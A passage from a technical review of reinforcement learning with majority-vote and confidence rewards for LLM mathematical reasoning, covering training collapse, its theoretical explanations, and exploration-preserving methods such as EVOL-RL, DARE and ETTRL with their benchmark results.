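The result for small updates is harder to interpret. He and colleagues attribute it to outdated votes, because most updates within a step then use responses from an older version of the policy. But a step with one problem per update also contains 64 updates instead of one, so 20 steps amount to 1,280 updates. Much of the apparent acceleration may come from changing the weights more often.

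When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data. They suggest that the limit is fundamental rather than an engineering problem. But their search for stable settings used only one small model and did not vary the learning rate. The results show that ordinary tuning delays collapse, but not whether a different training method could avoid it.

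The decline also occurs on MATH, where *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the accuracy of majority votes falls sharply when Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base train with a majority reward.

### Slow decline, short answers and repetition

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five different intrinsic rewards, tuning each one separately, and found three patterns of failure:

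- **Gradual decline.** With the majority reward and with self-certainty, accuracy declined slowly, and the model did not collapse within one pass over the data.
- **Ever shorter answers.** With sequence probability, responses became very brief, as its bias toward shorter text would predict.
- **Repetition.** With negative token entropy and with average log-probability, the model padded its responses with repeated text, which improves the average.

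Self-certainty was also the least sensitive to the number of responses and the size of the updates. But it improved accuracy less than the other confidence rewards, so it may have been stable partly because it changed the model less.

Other experiments show that a reward doesn't always fail in the same way. In the run by Joarder and colleagues, self-certainty failed abruptly, cutting responses to about a tenth of their length within 60 steps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, also saw response length drop suddenly in some runs, although all three rewards they tested average over the length of the response. The formula determines which shortcuts raise the reward, but the model and training settings affect which of them the model learns.

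### One answer to every problem

In the most extreme form of collapse, the model ignores the problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority reward, using 16 problems per step and 32 responses per problem. When they trained it on MATH or past AIME problems, its peak accuracy on separate test problems roughly matched the peak from training with known answers. When they trained it on DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 percent of the final accuracy reached with known answers, and then fell.

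By that peak, the model had trained on 6,400 to 9,600 problems, fewer than the 17,398 in the dataset, so the decline could begin before any problem was repeated. Repeated votes on the same problem can reinforce a wrong majority answer, but they can't explain a decline that starts this early. Training on one problem must have made the answers to others worse.

As accuracy fell, the majority reward and the KL divergence from the base model both jumped. Shafayat and colleagues found that the model was now writing an almost random string of tokens, followed by the same final answer for nearly every problem. Token entropy was therefore very high even though the final answers barely varied.

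Accuracy can fall even when the model still reasons correctly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two responses from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority training on science problems. In one, the model correctly calculated that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Every response to each problem ended in 0, so they all earned the full reward. The model could still solve both problems, so accuracy based on final answers can exaggerate how much ability a collapsed model has lost.

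A majority reward compares only responses to the same problem, so a model that answers 0 to every problem earns the maximum reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that ignoring the prompt is an optimal policy under this reward. A model that always gives its initial majority answer to each problem also earns the maximum. Both outcomes earn the same reward, so it can't explain why training leads to one rather than the other. The explanation has to come from how the updates interact.

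Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early. Testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers is enough to show when accuracy has peaked, although the method then requires some labels.

### Why small training sets last longer

He and colleagues found that the number of training problems makes a large difference. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority reward on random subsets of DAPO-17k, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Smaller subsets therefore repeated each problem more often:

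| Problems in the subset | Appearances per problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | about 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | about 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | about 2 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | about 1 | Collapse |

They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds. Training on 32 problems never collapsed, and training on 512 always did.

This is compatible with the evidence that repeating a few problems lets their errors build up, because repetition causes lock-in, whereas the runs on larger subsets ended in training collapse. With 32 problems, the majority reward quickly approached 1, so nearly all of those problems had locked in, but the model's accuracy on them held up. A small training set can protect average accuracy while still removing alternative answers. In Zhou and colleagues' TTRL experiments, the largest drop in pass@16 came after training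 on only 30 AIME problems.

The same distinction applies to training on a test set. He et al. compared training on AMC23, which has 40 problems, with training on DAPO-17k, using 40 problems per step in each. On AMC23, the majority reward and the verified reward both rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved. On DAPO-17k, accuracy rose and then fell. They conclude that test-time training is a safe use of intrinsic rewards. Their measurements support this for single-response accuracy, but they did not test whether training lowered pass@k.

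They attribute the difference to how much of the model's behavior changes. Training on 32 problems, they argue, overfits the model to those problems and barely changes its general policy, while training on hundreds of problems changes the whole model. As evidence, they report that after 600 steps, KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

This evidence is fairly weak. A twofold difference in divergence is small when one model works and the other has collapsed, and the collapse could have caused the larger divergence instead of resulting from it. He and colleagues measured the divergence only on the training problems, so it doesn't show how much the policy changed on other problems. The earlier test with 32 wrong majorities showed that changes from small training sets do reach other problems.

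### A preference shared by all problems

Ding gives a more specific explanation using the model from the previous section. In that model, each of $N$ problems has answers A and B and its own parameter, and all the problems share one more parameter, with strength λ.

The votes on every problem change the shared parameter, but a problem's own parameter changes only when that problem comes up. With more training problems, each one comes up less often, and its answer takes longer to settle. Until the answers settle, training on these problems amplifies any common shift toward A or B, so a larger training set gives that shift more time to grow.

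To calculate how much it grows, suppose that half the problems start with log-odds of $a$ and the other half with $-a$. If $w$ is a small shift common to all of them, then on average

$$\dot a=\frac{\eta}{N}F(a),\qquad \dot w=\eta\lambda^2F'(a)\,w$$

where η is the step size, $F$ is the average update from a problem's own votes and $F'$ is its slope. The first rate shrinks as $N$ grows, and the second does not. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

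$$\frac{d\log w}{da}=\lambda^2N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}$$

The shift stops growing when $F'$ reaches zero, which happens when the leading answer has a probability of about 0.79. Integrating up to that point gives the logarithm of the total growth:

$$\Lambda=\lambda^2N\log\frac{F^*}{F(a)}$$

Here $F^*$ is the largest value of $F$, about 0.0962. In Ding's simulations, collapse became more likely than not when Λ passed about 2.6, which means that the shift had grown about 13-fold. The critical number of problems is therefore

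$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\log\big(F^*/F(a)\big)}$$

If λ = 0.1 and the initial log-odds is 0.5, the leading answer has a probability of 0.62. $F(0.5)$ is then 0.0576 and the logarithm is 0.514, so the threshold is 2.6/(0.01 × 0.514), or about 506 problems. With 128 problems, the shift would only double. In Ding's simulations with these values, the threshold was about 536 problems. Accuracy stayed near its starting level of 80 percent below the threshold but fell to 50 percent above it, because every problem then ended with the same answer.

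The threshold of 506 problems is close to the range in which He and colleagues saw collapse begin, but this isn't evidence for the theory, because Ding chose λ = 0.1 for illustration and did not measure it in a language model. The threshold would be about 126 problems with λ = 0.2 and about 2,020 with λ = 0.05.

A better reason to take the theory seriously is that it explains why every subset of 512 or more problems collapsed within the same 600 steps. How much the shift grows per step doesn't depend on the number of problems, so a very large training set should collapse after about as many steps as a moderately large one. A small set avoids collapse because its problems settle before the shift has grown much.

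The theory also predicts that models with more confident initial answers are more stable. In the simulations, the threshold was 189 problems when the leading answers started at a probability of 0.54, and 8,740 when they started at 0.75. When they started above 0.79, the answer did not change on any problem, even in runs ten times as long.

The theory fits the effect of group size less well. Ding's threshold for GRPO rises from 548 problems with three responses per vote to 1,557 with 16, so larger groups should be safer, but He et al. found that larger groups collapsed earlier. However, Ding adjusted the step size to keep updates similarly strong at every group size, and the experiments on language models did not. Larger groups might therefore collapse earlier because they train faster, not because collapse is more likely at a given stage of training.

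Updates that spread between problems can also protect the model. If becoming more confident about one problem makes the model more confident in its existing answers to others, all the problems settle sooner. Ding calls this a prediction-aligned coupling. With λ = 0.1, a coupling of this kind half as strong was enough to prevent collapse in simulations with up to 32,768 problems. Whether a training set is too large therefore depends on which of the two effects is stronger in the model.

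### Tests on a small Transformer

The two-layer Transformer in Ding's experiments reads six digits and decides whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. Ding first trained it briefly with known answers, which made it partly competent, and then trained it with a majority reward, using three sampled answers per vote.

In a version that started with 82 percent accuracy, none of six runs collapsed with 16 training problems, and all six collapsed with 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the network less certain of its answers, increased the total number of collapses across all sizes from 29 to 37 out of 42 runs.

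The strongest evidence still comes from removing the shared direction, after which the network did not collapse in any of 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared direction back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

Predicting which runs will collapse is much harder. Ding measured how strongly the problems influenced each other before training, then simulated each run from those measurements. The simulations correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse for 71 percent of the combinations of network and training-set size, but always predicting collapse would have been right for 73 percent. One network should have had almost no growth in the shared preference, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The predictions fail partly because training changes how strongly the problems influence each other. Ding did not test any pretrained language models, so the theory can't yet predict how many mathematics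 problems are safe to train on.

He also tried to stop the collapse with a marginal-entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its answers evenly across a batch. Each problem can still settle on one answer, but the bonus shrinks as more problems settle on the same one. In theory, a weight of 0.5 is always enough to stop a shift shared across problems from growing.

On the small Transformer, 7 of 8 runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of 24 collapsed with a bonus weight of 0.5 or more. But accuracy still fell to about chance. The network gave both answers equally often and with confidence, but it chose between them by a rule unrelated to the sums. Some other shared directions push one group of problems toward A and another toward B, which leaves the overall balance unchanged. Once the bonus had blocked the strongest shared direction, training followed one of these instead.

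Varied answers across problems are therefore weak evidence that the model is still solving them. The bonus also assumes that the correct answers are evenly spread, and Ding notes that it is unsuitable when they are spread very unevenly.

### The loss of words such as "but" and "wait"

Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to changes within the reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, with 128 problems per step. The rewards were self-certainty, negative token entropy and average log-probability. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps, or a third of one pass over the problems, then gradually declined to below its starting level. Qwen2.5-Math, however, kept improving.

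They found that the early gains came mostly from following instructions better, such as putting the answer in the required format, while reasoning improved only a little. After about 20 steps, the proportion of wrong answers rose even when they ignored formatting in grading.

Zhang and colleagues found that transitional words became less frequent during training, and they use this to explain the decline. "But" and "wait" often introduce a doubt about an earlier step, and "since" and "because" introduce a more detailed argument. The model is often uncertain at these points because it could either continue or change direction, so a reward for low entropy discourages such words. A model that rarely writes "wait" may also be less likely to go back and correct a mistake.

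A confidence reward could plausibly damage exploration within a single response this way. But the evidence is only a correlation, since the words became rarer while accuracy fell. A direct test would be to keep these words at their original frequency during training and check whether accuracy still falls. Zhang and colleagues also left majority rewards for future work, and those don't penalize uncertain tokens directly.

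They also argue that a model's initial entropy determines whether confidence rewards can help. Base models, which tend to have high entropy, improved, while instruction-tuned models, which have lower entropy, gained little or got worse. To test the idea, they blended the weights of base and instruction-tuned models in different proportions and trained the mixtures with self-certainty as the reward.

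He and colleagues reply that low entropy often goes with greater stability. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model fine-tuned on worked solutions, had lower initial entropy than Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its reward accuracy stayed above 80 percent throughout majority training, while that of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell almost to zero. Among Llama models, the base model collapsed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later. They argue that the base models should have lasted longer if high entropy helped a model reason under these rewards. They conclude that falling entropy is a consequence of sharpening and can't be used to predict whether sharpening will help.

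The two findings are compatible, because a base model can have more to gain at first, especially if it hasn't learned the answer format, and still collapse sooner. The reply is also weak evidence about transitional words, since comparing models can't show what happens when one model loses those words during training. Low entropy doesn't guarantee stability, since the general instruction-tuned Qwen model reached complete agreement just as the base model did. The fine-tuned model that lasted had also learned from many good solutions, so its answers were probably correct more often, as well as more certain.

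### Using collapse to compare models

Some models collapse much sooner than others, so He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse as a measure of how suitable a model is for training with verified rewards. Their Model Collapse Step is the first step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent during majority training. They reason that a model lasts longer if its confident answers are usually correct, which should also help it learn from verified rewards.

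They tested this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, comparing each model's collapse step with its gain on AIME 2024 from one training pass over DAPO-17k with verified rewards. Models that took longer to collapse generally gained more, and the collapse step predicted the gains at least as well as the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. Random guessing on multiple-choice questions can inflate pass@k but not the collapse step.

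The test takes less computation than full training because it can use settings that cause an early collapse. With one problem per update, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. He and colleagues estimate that the test took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models with verified rewards. The models' ranking stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed the settings.

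Reward accuracy can't be calculated without known answers, because it compares the majority reward with the verified reward. He and colleagues say it doesn't need them, but that is true only of the training. A user without known answers would need another sign of collapse, such as the model giving the same answer to unrelated problems.

The sample of seven models is also small, and the models form two groups. Three collapsed within 22 steps, and four lasted at least 112. A strong correlation could mostly reflect the difference between these groups, and the measure might be much less useful for choosing between similar models. He and colleagues also found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted considerably longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and that a 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model outlasted its 8-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps. They suggest that larger models are more sensitive to errors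 in the majority reward. If so, the collapse step depends partly on model size, and a later collapse doesn't always mean that the model is a better starting point for verified training.

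## Can exploration be preserved, and what does it cost?

Most methods for preserving exploration when correct answers are unknown modify one or two parts of plain TTRL. EVOL-RL rewards unusual reasoning, and TTRL-CoCoV treats problems differently depending on how much the model's answers agree. DARE adds a bonus for rarer answers, and ETTRL changes how the model samples and how strongly it learns from each response. Their developers report that all four methods achieve better single-sample accuracy than TTRL, which suggests that preserving variety need not reduce accuracy. Hwang and Hwang calculated how strong an exploration term must be to prevent lock-in, but found a substantial drawback when they tested one.

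### Rewarding unusual reasoning

Zhou and colleagues keep the majority vote in EVOL-RL but also score each response for novelty. The method converts the reasoning in each response into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how similar the vectors are. Let $\bar s_i$ be a response's average similarity to the others on its side of the vote, and $m_i$ its highest similarity to any other response in the batch. Its novelty is

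$$u_i=1-\tfrac12\bar s_i-\tfrac12 m_i$$

EVOL-RL rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1, separately for the majority and the minority. If $\tilde u_i$ is the rescaled score, the reward is

$$r_i=\begin{cases}0.5+0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if the answer won the vote}\\ -1+0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if it lost}\\ -1 & \text{if there is no readable answer}\end{cases}$$

In the earlier group, four responses end in 12, three in the correct answer 15 and one in 9. If the rescaled scores are 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 in the majority and 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in the minority, the advantages range from +1.31 to +0.66 for the responses ending in 12 and from −0.65 to −1.30 for the others. A correct minority response still loses probability, but only half as much if its reasoning is unusual.

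When all eight responses agree, a majority reward produces no update, but EVOL-RL still gives higher rewards to less common routes to the answer. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes a collapsed policy unstable. However, the effect applies to routes more than to answers. If seven responses end in 12 and one ends in 15, the reward for the one ending in 15 is at least 1 lower than for any of the others, so this reward alone would not stop the policy from settling on a single final answer.

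EVOL-RL also adds a bonus for token entropy to the training objective and raises the upper clipping limit to help rare tokens. The table shows average scores over the same five benchmarks as before, in percent:

| Model | Trained on | pass@1, TTRL | pass@1, EVOL-RL | pass@16, TTRL | pass@16, EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH training set | 34.7 | 41.4 | 59.1 | 70.0 |
| | MATH-500 | 36.1 | 40.8 | 57.8 | 70.0 |
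| | AIME 2024 | 34.8 | 41.0 | 51.8 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH training set | 41.0 | 46.0 | 63.1 | 72.6 |
| | MATH-500 | 42.9 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 73.4 |
| | AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 44.9 | 55.1 | 68.6 |

EVOL-RL had higher pass@16 than TTRL in all 30 comparisons and higher pass@1 in 29. The exception was the larger model trained and tested on MATH-500, where EVOL-RL's pass@1 was 1 point lower. EVOL-RL also raised pass@16 above the untrained model's in 29 of 30 comparisons.

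Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the method from the smaller model's training. Removing the novelty reward lowered average pass@16 from 70.0 to 61.0 percent when the model was trained on MATH-500, but only from 69.0 to 66.5 percent when it was trained on AIME 2024. Without the entropy bonus, pass@1 after training on AIME 2024 was 31.2 percent, the same as before training. With the novelty reward but neither of the other two parts, pass@16 was still 8 to 9 points above TTRL's. The novelty reward helps, but on a small training set the standard methods for keeping entropy high matter at least as much.

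### Adding variety only where the model agrees with itself

Li, Shan and colleagues developed TTRL-CoCoV after finding that a training objective designed to improve pass@k didn't work well with majority answers. The objective gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves, where the majority answer is often wrong.

Their method measures confidence as the share of responses that give the majority answer, and uses two thresholds. Above the upper threshold, it trusts the majority answer and adds a small reward for responses of unusual length:

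$$R_{\text{div}}=0.05\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{|l_i-\mu|}{\sigma},\,2\right)$$

Here $l_i$ is the response's length, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of length among the responses that match the majority answer. If the mean is 800 tokens and the standard deviation is 200, a response of 500 or 1,100 tokens gets an extra reward of 0.075, and a response of 800 tokens gets none. The extra reward can't exceed 0.1. The model could get some of this reward just by padding or shortening its text.

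Below the lower threshold, the same model checks the most common candidate answers and keeps those it judges correct more than half the time. The most frequent of these becomes the pseudo-label. If no candidate passes, the method skips the problem. Between the two thresholds, the method uses the ordinary majority answer because checking improved the labels very little there.

Across six benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 42.5 percent pass@1 with TTRL-CoCoV, compared with 32.7 percent with TTRL, and 70.0 percent pass@16, compared with 51.3 percent. For Qwen3-8B-Base, average pass@1 was 44.4 percent instead of 38.2 percent, and pass@16 was 72.5 percent instead of 59.5 percent. Both models scored higher with TTRL-CoCoV on both measures on every benchmark. The smaller model's pass@16 almost equalled the 70.2 percent it reached with verified rewards, but its pass@1 was 3 points lower than with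 those rewards.

These averages don't show how much of the gain comes from variety. On uncertain problems, the method replaces some majority answers and skips others, which could improve both scores even without the length reward.

### A bonus for rarer answers

Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, reward each answer according to both its frequency and the model's certainty. Their method, DARE, divides the number of responses that give an answer by their average token entropy, then rescales the results to sum to one. This gives each answer a weight $\hat p$. The reward adds a bonus:

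$$r=\hat p+\alpha\,(1-s)(1-u)$$

where $s$ is the answer's share of the group, $u$ is its average token entropy, and α is between 0 and 1. DARE also discards answers whose weight is below a threshold.

If all answers have the same entropy, $\hat p$ equals $s$ and the reward becomes

$$r=\alpha(1-u)+\big[1-\alpha(1-u)\big]s$$

For an entropy between 0 and 1, this is the original share multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. GRPO removes the constant by subtracting the mean, and removes the multiplier by dividing by the standard deviation. The bonus therefore doesn't affect the advantages unless the answers differ in entropy.

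When they do differ, DARE can put a minority answer ahead. Suppose the responses ending in 12, 15 and 9 have mean entropies of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. Their weights $\hat p$ are then 0.43, 0.49 and 0.08, so the correct answer, 15, leads even before the bonus. If the entropies for 12 and 15 were swapped, the wrong answer's lead would grow. DARE is thus partly a confidence reward, and it depends on the model being more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones.

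The experimental results are consistent with this. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the weights alone gave 16.6 percent on AIME 2024, and adding the bonus raised this to 17.2 percent. With Qwen3-1.7B, adding the bonus lowered the score from 24.7 to 24.3 percent. The full method, which also discards rare answers, reached 19.8 percent with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 26.3 percent with Qwen3-1.7B.

### Branching at uncertain tokens

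*ETTRL* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) creates some of the variety among responses by branching at uncertain tokens, instead of sampling every response separately. It generates 12 full responses, selects the two most uncertain tokens in each, and generates two new continuations from each of those points, for a total of 12 × (1 + 2 × 2) = 60 responses. Because each branch reuses the text before it, this takes only about 60 percent of the tokens that 60 separate responses would, if the branching points fall evenly along the text.

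Branches that share an opening also share any mistakes in it, so 60 branched responses provide less independent evidence than 60 separate ones. Du and colleagues found that TTRL's accuracy drops sharply as its responses share more text. In ETTRL, the extra variety at uncertain tokens apparently outweighed this drawback on most benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues also tested two changes to the advantages. If a share $f$ of the group gives the winning answer, each of those responses gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. This is 3 when the winning answer has 10 percent of the votes, but only 0.65 when it has 70 percent. Early in training on AIME problems, the winning share is often below 10 percent, so the least reliable votes produce the largest updates. One of the changes limits advantages to between −2 and 2, which reduces the update whenever the winning share is below 20 percent.

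The other change, reshaping, increases the magnitude of advantages for responses with below-average entropy and reduces it for the rest, by up to 20 percent. This weakens the reward for uncertain majority responses but strengthens the penalty for confident minority ones. In the example above, the correct answer would lose more probability than under plain TTRL, whereas DARE would favour it.

Both papers report pass@1 only, so they don't show whether the methods preserve solutions that appear in a minority of responses. In the table, each cell gives TTRL's score and then the new method's, in percent:

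| Method | Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARE | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 → 19.8 | 47.3 → 50.2 | 73.0 → 73.6 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 24.0 → 26.3 | 52.9 → 55.7 | 78.2 → 79.6 |
| ETTRL, branching | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 → 21.0 | 48.9 → 50.8 | 73.0 → 76.9 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 7.9 → 9.2 | 40.7 → 41.7 | 72.2 → 71.7 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0 → 16.9 | 32.3 → 35.4 | 63.7 → 59.5 |
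| ETTRL, reshaping | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 → 19.6 | 48.9 → 51.0 | 73.0 → 77.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 7.9 → 13.1 | 40.7 → 41.4 | 72.2 → 72.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0 → 13.5 | 32.3 → 36.4 | 63.7 → 61.3 |

The AIME gains are at most about two problems out of 30. On MATH-500, a much larger test, the Llama model lost 2 to 4 points with ETTRL.

### How strong must exploration be?

The developers of these methods choose the strength of each term by trial and error. Hwang and Hwang instead calculate the strength needed to prevent lock-in on a single problem. Their simplest case is the agreement reward described earlier, combined with a pull toward giving all $n$ answers equal probability. The logit of answer $i$ then changes at the rate

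$$\dot z_i=p_i(p_i-S)+c\left(\frac1n-p_i\right),\qquad S=\sum_j p_j^2$$

where $c$ is the weight of the exploration term.

Suppose one answer leads with probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally, so that each has $y=(1-M)/(n-1)$. Subtracting the rate for one of the others from the rate for the leader gives

$$\dot z_{\text{lead}}-\dot z_{\text{other}}=(M-y)(M+y-S-c)$$

Since $S=M^2+(1-M)^2/(n-1)$, the terms $M+y-S$ simplify to $\frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M)$. The leader therefore gains probability when

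$$c<\frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

and loses it when $c$ is larger. The right-hand side equals $1/n$ when all answers are equally likely. It rises to a maximum of $n/(4(n-1))$ when the leader has half the probability, then falls back to zero. For ten answers, the two boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28.

Three cases follow for ten answers:

- With $c=0.05$, any small lead grows until the leader has about 95 percent of the probability. Only concentrated policies are stable.
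- With $c=0.2$, the start decides. A leader below about 0.24 falls back until all answers have 0.10, while one above that grows to about 0.76.
- With $c=0.3$, the leader loses its lead from any starting point, and the policy ends with all ten answers equally likely.

Hwang and Hwang prove that the same boundaries hold when the other answers start with unequal probabilities, although the starting probabilities then have a more complicated effect between the boundaries. Above the upper boundary, this kind of exploration prevents lock-in only by removing every preference among answers, which would leave accuracy at the level of guessing.

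The boundaries also depend on the reward. With ten answers and groups of 16, they are about 0.09 and 0.24 for the agreement reward. These are slightly lower than the values above because each response is compared with only 15 others. For the majority reward without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the boundaries are 0.36 and 0.77. A weight that works with one reward can therefore be far too small for another.

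### Why prevention is cheapest early

The condition that determines when the leading answer gains probability also gives the weight needed to stop that gain at each point in training. With ten answers, a weight just above 0.10 is enough when the probabilities are almost equal. The required weight rises to 0.18 when the leading answer has a probability of 0.2, and to 0.23 when it has 0.3. Once the leading answer has half the probability or more, only a weight above 0.28 brings the policy back to an even spread.

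For example, a weight of 0.2 keeps a leading answer that starts with a probability of 0.2 from taking over. If training adds the same weight only after that answer has reached 0.95, its probability falls to 0.76 and stays there, so the policy regains some variety but the same answer still dominates.

Hwang and Hwang found this difference in a language model too. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, using the majority reward and a bonus for rare answers. When they added the bonus after GRPO's division, some bonus weights that kept a spread policy from collapsing were too weak to reverse a collapse that had already happened. This fits Lin and colleagues' observation that correct answers disappear early, and suggests that adding exploration only after accuracy falls may be too late.

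### Before or after GRPO's division

A bonus for rare answers can keep a leading answer without giving it all the probability. Hwang and Hwang analyse a bonus of

$$b=-\log\frac{N}{G}$$

where $N$ is the number of responses in the group that share the answer. Near lock-in, most groups are unanimous. In most of the rest, $G-1$ responses give the leading answer and one gives something else. The majority reward is 1 for the leading answer and 0 for the other one. If the bonus has weight $c$, the other response's total reward minus that of the leading answer is

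$$c\log G-\left(1+c\log\frac{G}{G-1}\right)=c\log(G-1)-1$$

The rare answer therefore gains probability only if $c$ is greater than $1/\log(G-1)$. For groups of 16, this is 0.37.

The calculation assumes that the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The division changes the size of the difference but not its sign. In a group of 16, the single rare response gets an advantage of −3.87 when the weight is slightly below 0.37 and +3.87 when it is slightly above.

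If training adds the bonus after dividing the majority reward by its standard deviation, the bonus has to overcome a larger difference between the two responses. The standard deviation in this group is $\sqrt{15}/16$, or 0.242, so the difference grows from 1 to 4.13, and the bonus needs a weight of 1.53 to overcome it.

When the policy is still spread out, groups split more evenly and the standard deviation is larger, so the division enlarges the reward less. A bonus after the division then needs two to three times the original threshold rather than four:

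| Placement and starting policy | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the division, any start | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| After it, spread over free-form answers | 1.38 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| After it, near lock-in | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.67 | 1.95 |

These values were calculated exactly for policies with one leading answer and equally likely alternatives, and they don't prove the result for other policies. In the MMLU-Pro runs, Hwang and Hwang tested weights at about 0.8 and 1.2 times the predicted threshold for spread policies, with group sizes from 8 to 64. Every run collapsed at the lower weight, and none did at the higher one.

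KL penalties and token-entropy bonuses are usually added to the training objective after the division, so they also weaken relative to the reward as the policy concentrates. Hwang and Hwang roughly compare TTRL's KL coefficient of 0.001 with the uniform pull and estimate that it is far too small to prevent lock-in.

The learning rate can matter in the same way. If exploration is part of the training objective, a higher learning rate strengthens the effects of exploration and reward together, so the threshold hardly moves. In a small test network, the threshold changed by at most 9 percent when the learning rate varied by up to a factor of ten. But if a separate step spreads the probabilities after each update, doubling the learning rate doubles the amount of spreading needed.

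### Why a higher temperature only buys time

In Hwang and Hwang's theory, raising the sampling temperature to keep answers varied changes how fast the policy concentrates but not where it ends up, because the same answer still leads. For example, a temperature of 2 changes two answers' probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.55 and 0.45. The first answer still gets more votes, so training still increases its lead.

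With a temperature of 2 in both sampling and training, the gap between the logits must be twice as large than at temperature 1 to produce the same probabilities, and each update moves it half as far. Reaching the same concentration therefore takes about four times as long. An exploration term, by contrast, pushes probability away from the most likely output and can offset the reward's effect.

Language models apply temperature to tokens rather than final answers, so changing it can also change which answer is most common. Liu and colleagues found that very high temperatures made majority answers less accurate and could cause training to collapse. In experiments by He and colleagues, runs at a temperature of 1.2 lasted longer but were less accurate, which is consistent with the theory.

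### The cost on MATH-500

Hwang and Hwang tested the rare-answer bonus with full written solutions by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems. They used the known answers to choose problems so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. Each run took 200 steps with groups of eight.

For groups of eight, the predicted threshold for the bonus's weight is 0.51 when the bonus is applied before the division. By the end of the runs without the bonus, one answer held at least 95 percent of the samples on 66 to 79 percent of problems. These percentages exclude problems that were already concentrated at the start or had too many unreadable answers. Applying the bonus before the division with a weight of 0.6 reduced the share of such problems to below 2 percent in all six runs. Applying it after the division with the same weight had almost no effect, leaving the share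 at 62 to 77 percent. Based on runs with other weights, the threshold is between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it, in line with the predictions.

The bonus before the division had these effects on accuracy, in percent:

| Score | Before training | TTRL | TTRL with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 35.4 | 48.1 | 36.5 |
| pass@32 | – | 56.1 | 71.0 |
| Best of 32, chosen by a scoring model | 60.3 | 52.6 | 56.9 |

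The bonus raised pass@32 by 15 points but lowered pass@1 by 12, erasing almost all of TTRL's gain. If the model had settled on its initial leading answer to every problem, pass@1 would have been about 50 percent, close to TTRL's 48.1. TTRL therefore seems to have gained accuracy mainly by concentrating the model's responses on answers that already led, which the bonus prevented.

In the last row, a separate model that scores reasoning steps chose the best of 32 solutions. It did better with solutions from the untrained model than with those from either trained one. The bonus recovered about half of what TTRL had lost. For a user who can generate 32 samples and run a scoring model, not training was the best option here.

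The cost might be smaller, relative to the benefits of training, on problems other than the 128 that Hwang and Hwang used. On those problems, TTRL didn't make majority votes more accurate, so the bonus had no better votes to build on. Zhou and colleagues tested EVOL-RL, and Li, Shan and colleagues tested TTRL-CoCoV, on problems with more room for improvement. Both methods also do more than spread probability over answers. EVOL-RL varies the reasoning that leads to the winning answer, and TTRL-CoCoV changes some of the pseudo-labels. The TTRL baselines in these two studies had also lost much of their variety, which made them easier to beat. Hwang and Hwang didn't test either method, so we don't know how well EVOL-RL or TTRL-CoCoV would do on their problems.

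### Why a minority answer survives but doesn't win

The uniform pull and the rare-answer bonus depend only on how often each answer appears, not on which answer it is. Hwang and Hwang prove that combining any such term with an agreement or majority reward preserves, on average, the order of the answers' probabilities.

Before a minority answer could overtake the leader, the two would have to become equally probable. They would then get the same reward, bonus and update, so they would stay equally probable. In the earlier group, a strong bonus could bring the probabilities of 12 and 15 closer together, but it could not make 15 more probable than 12.

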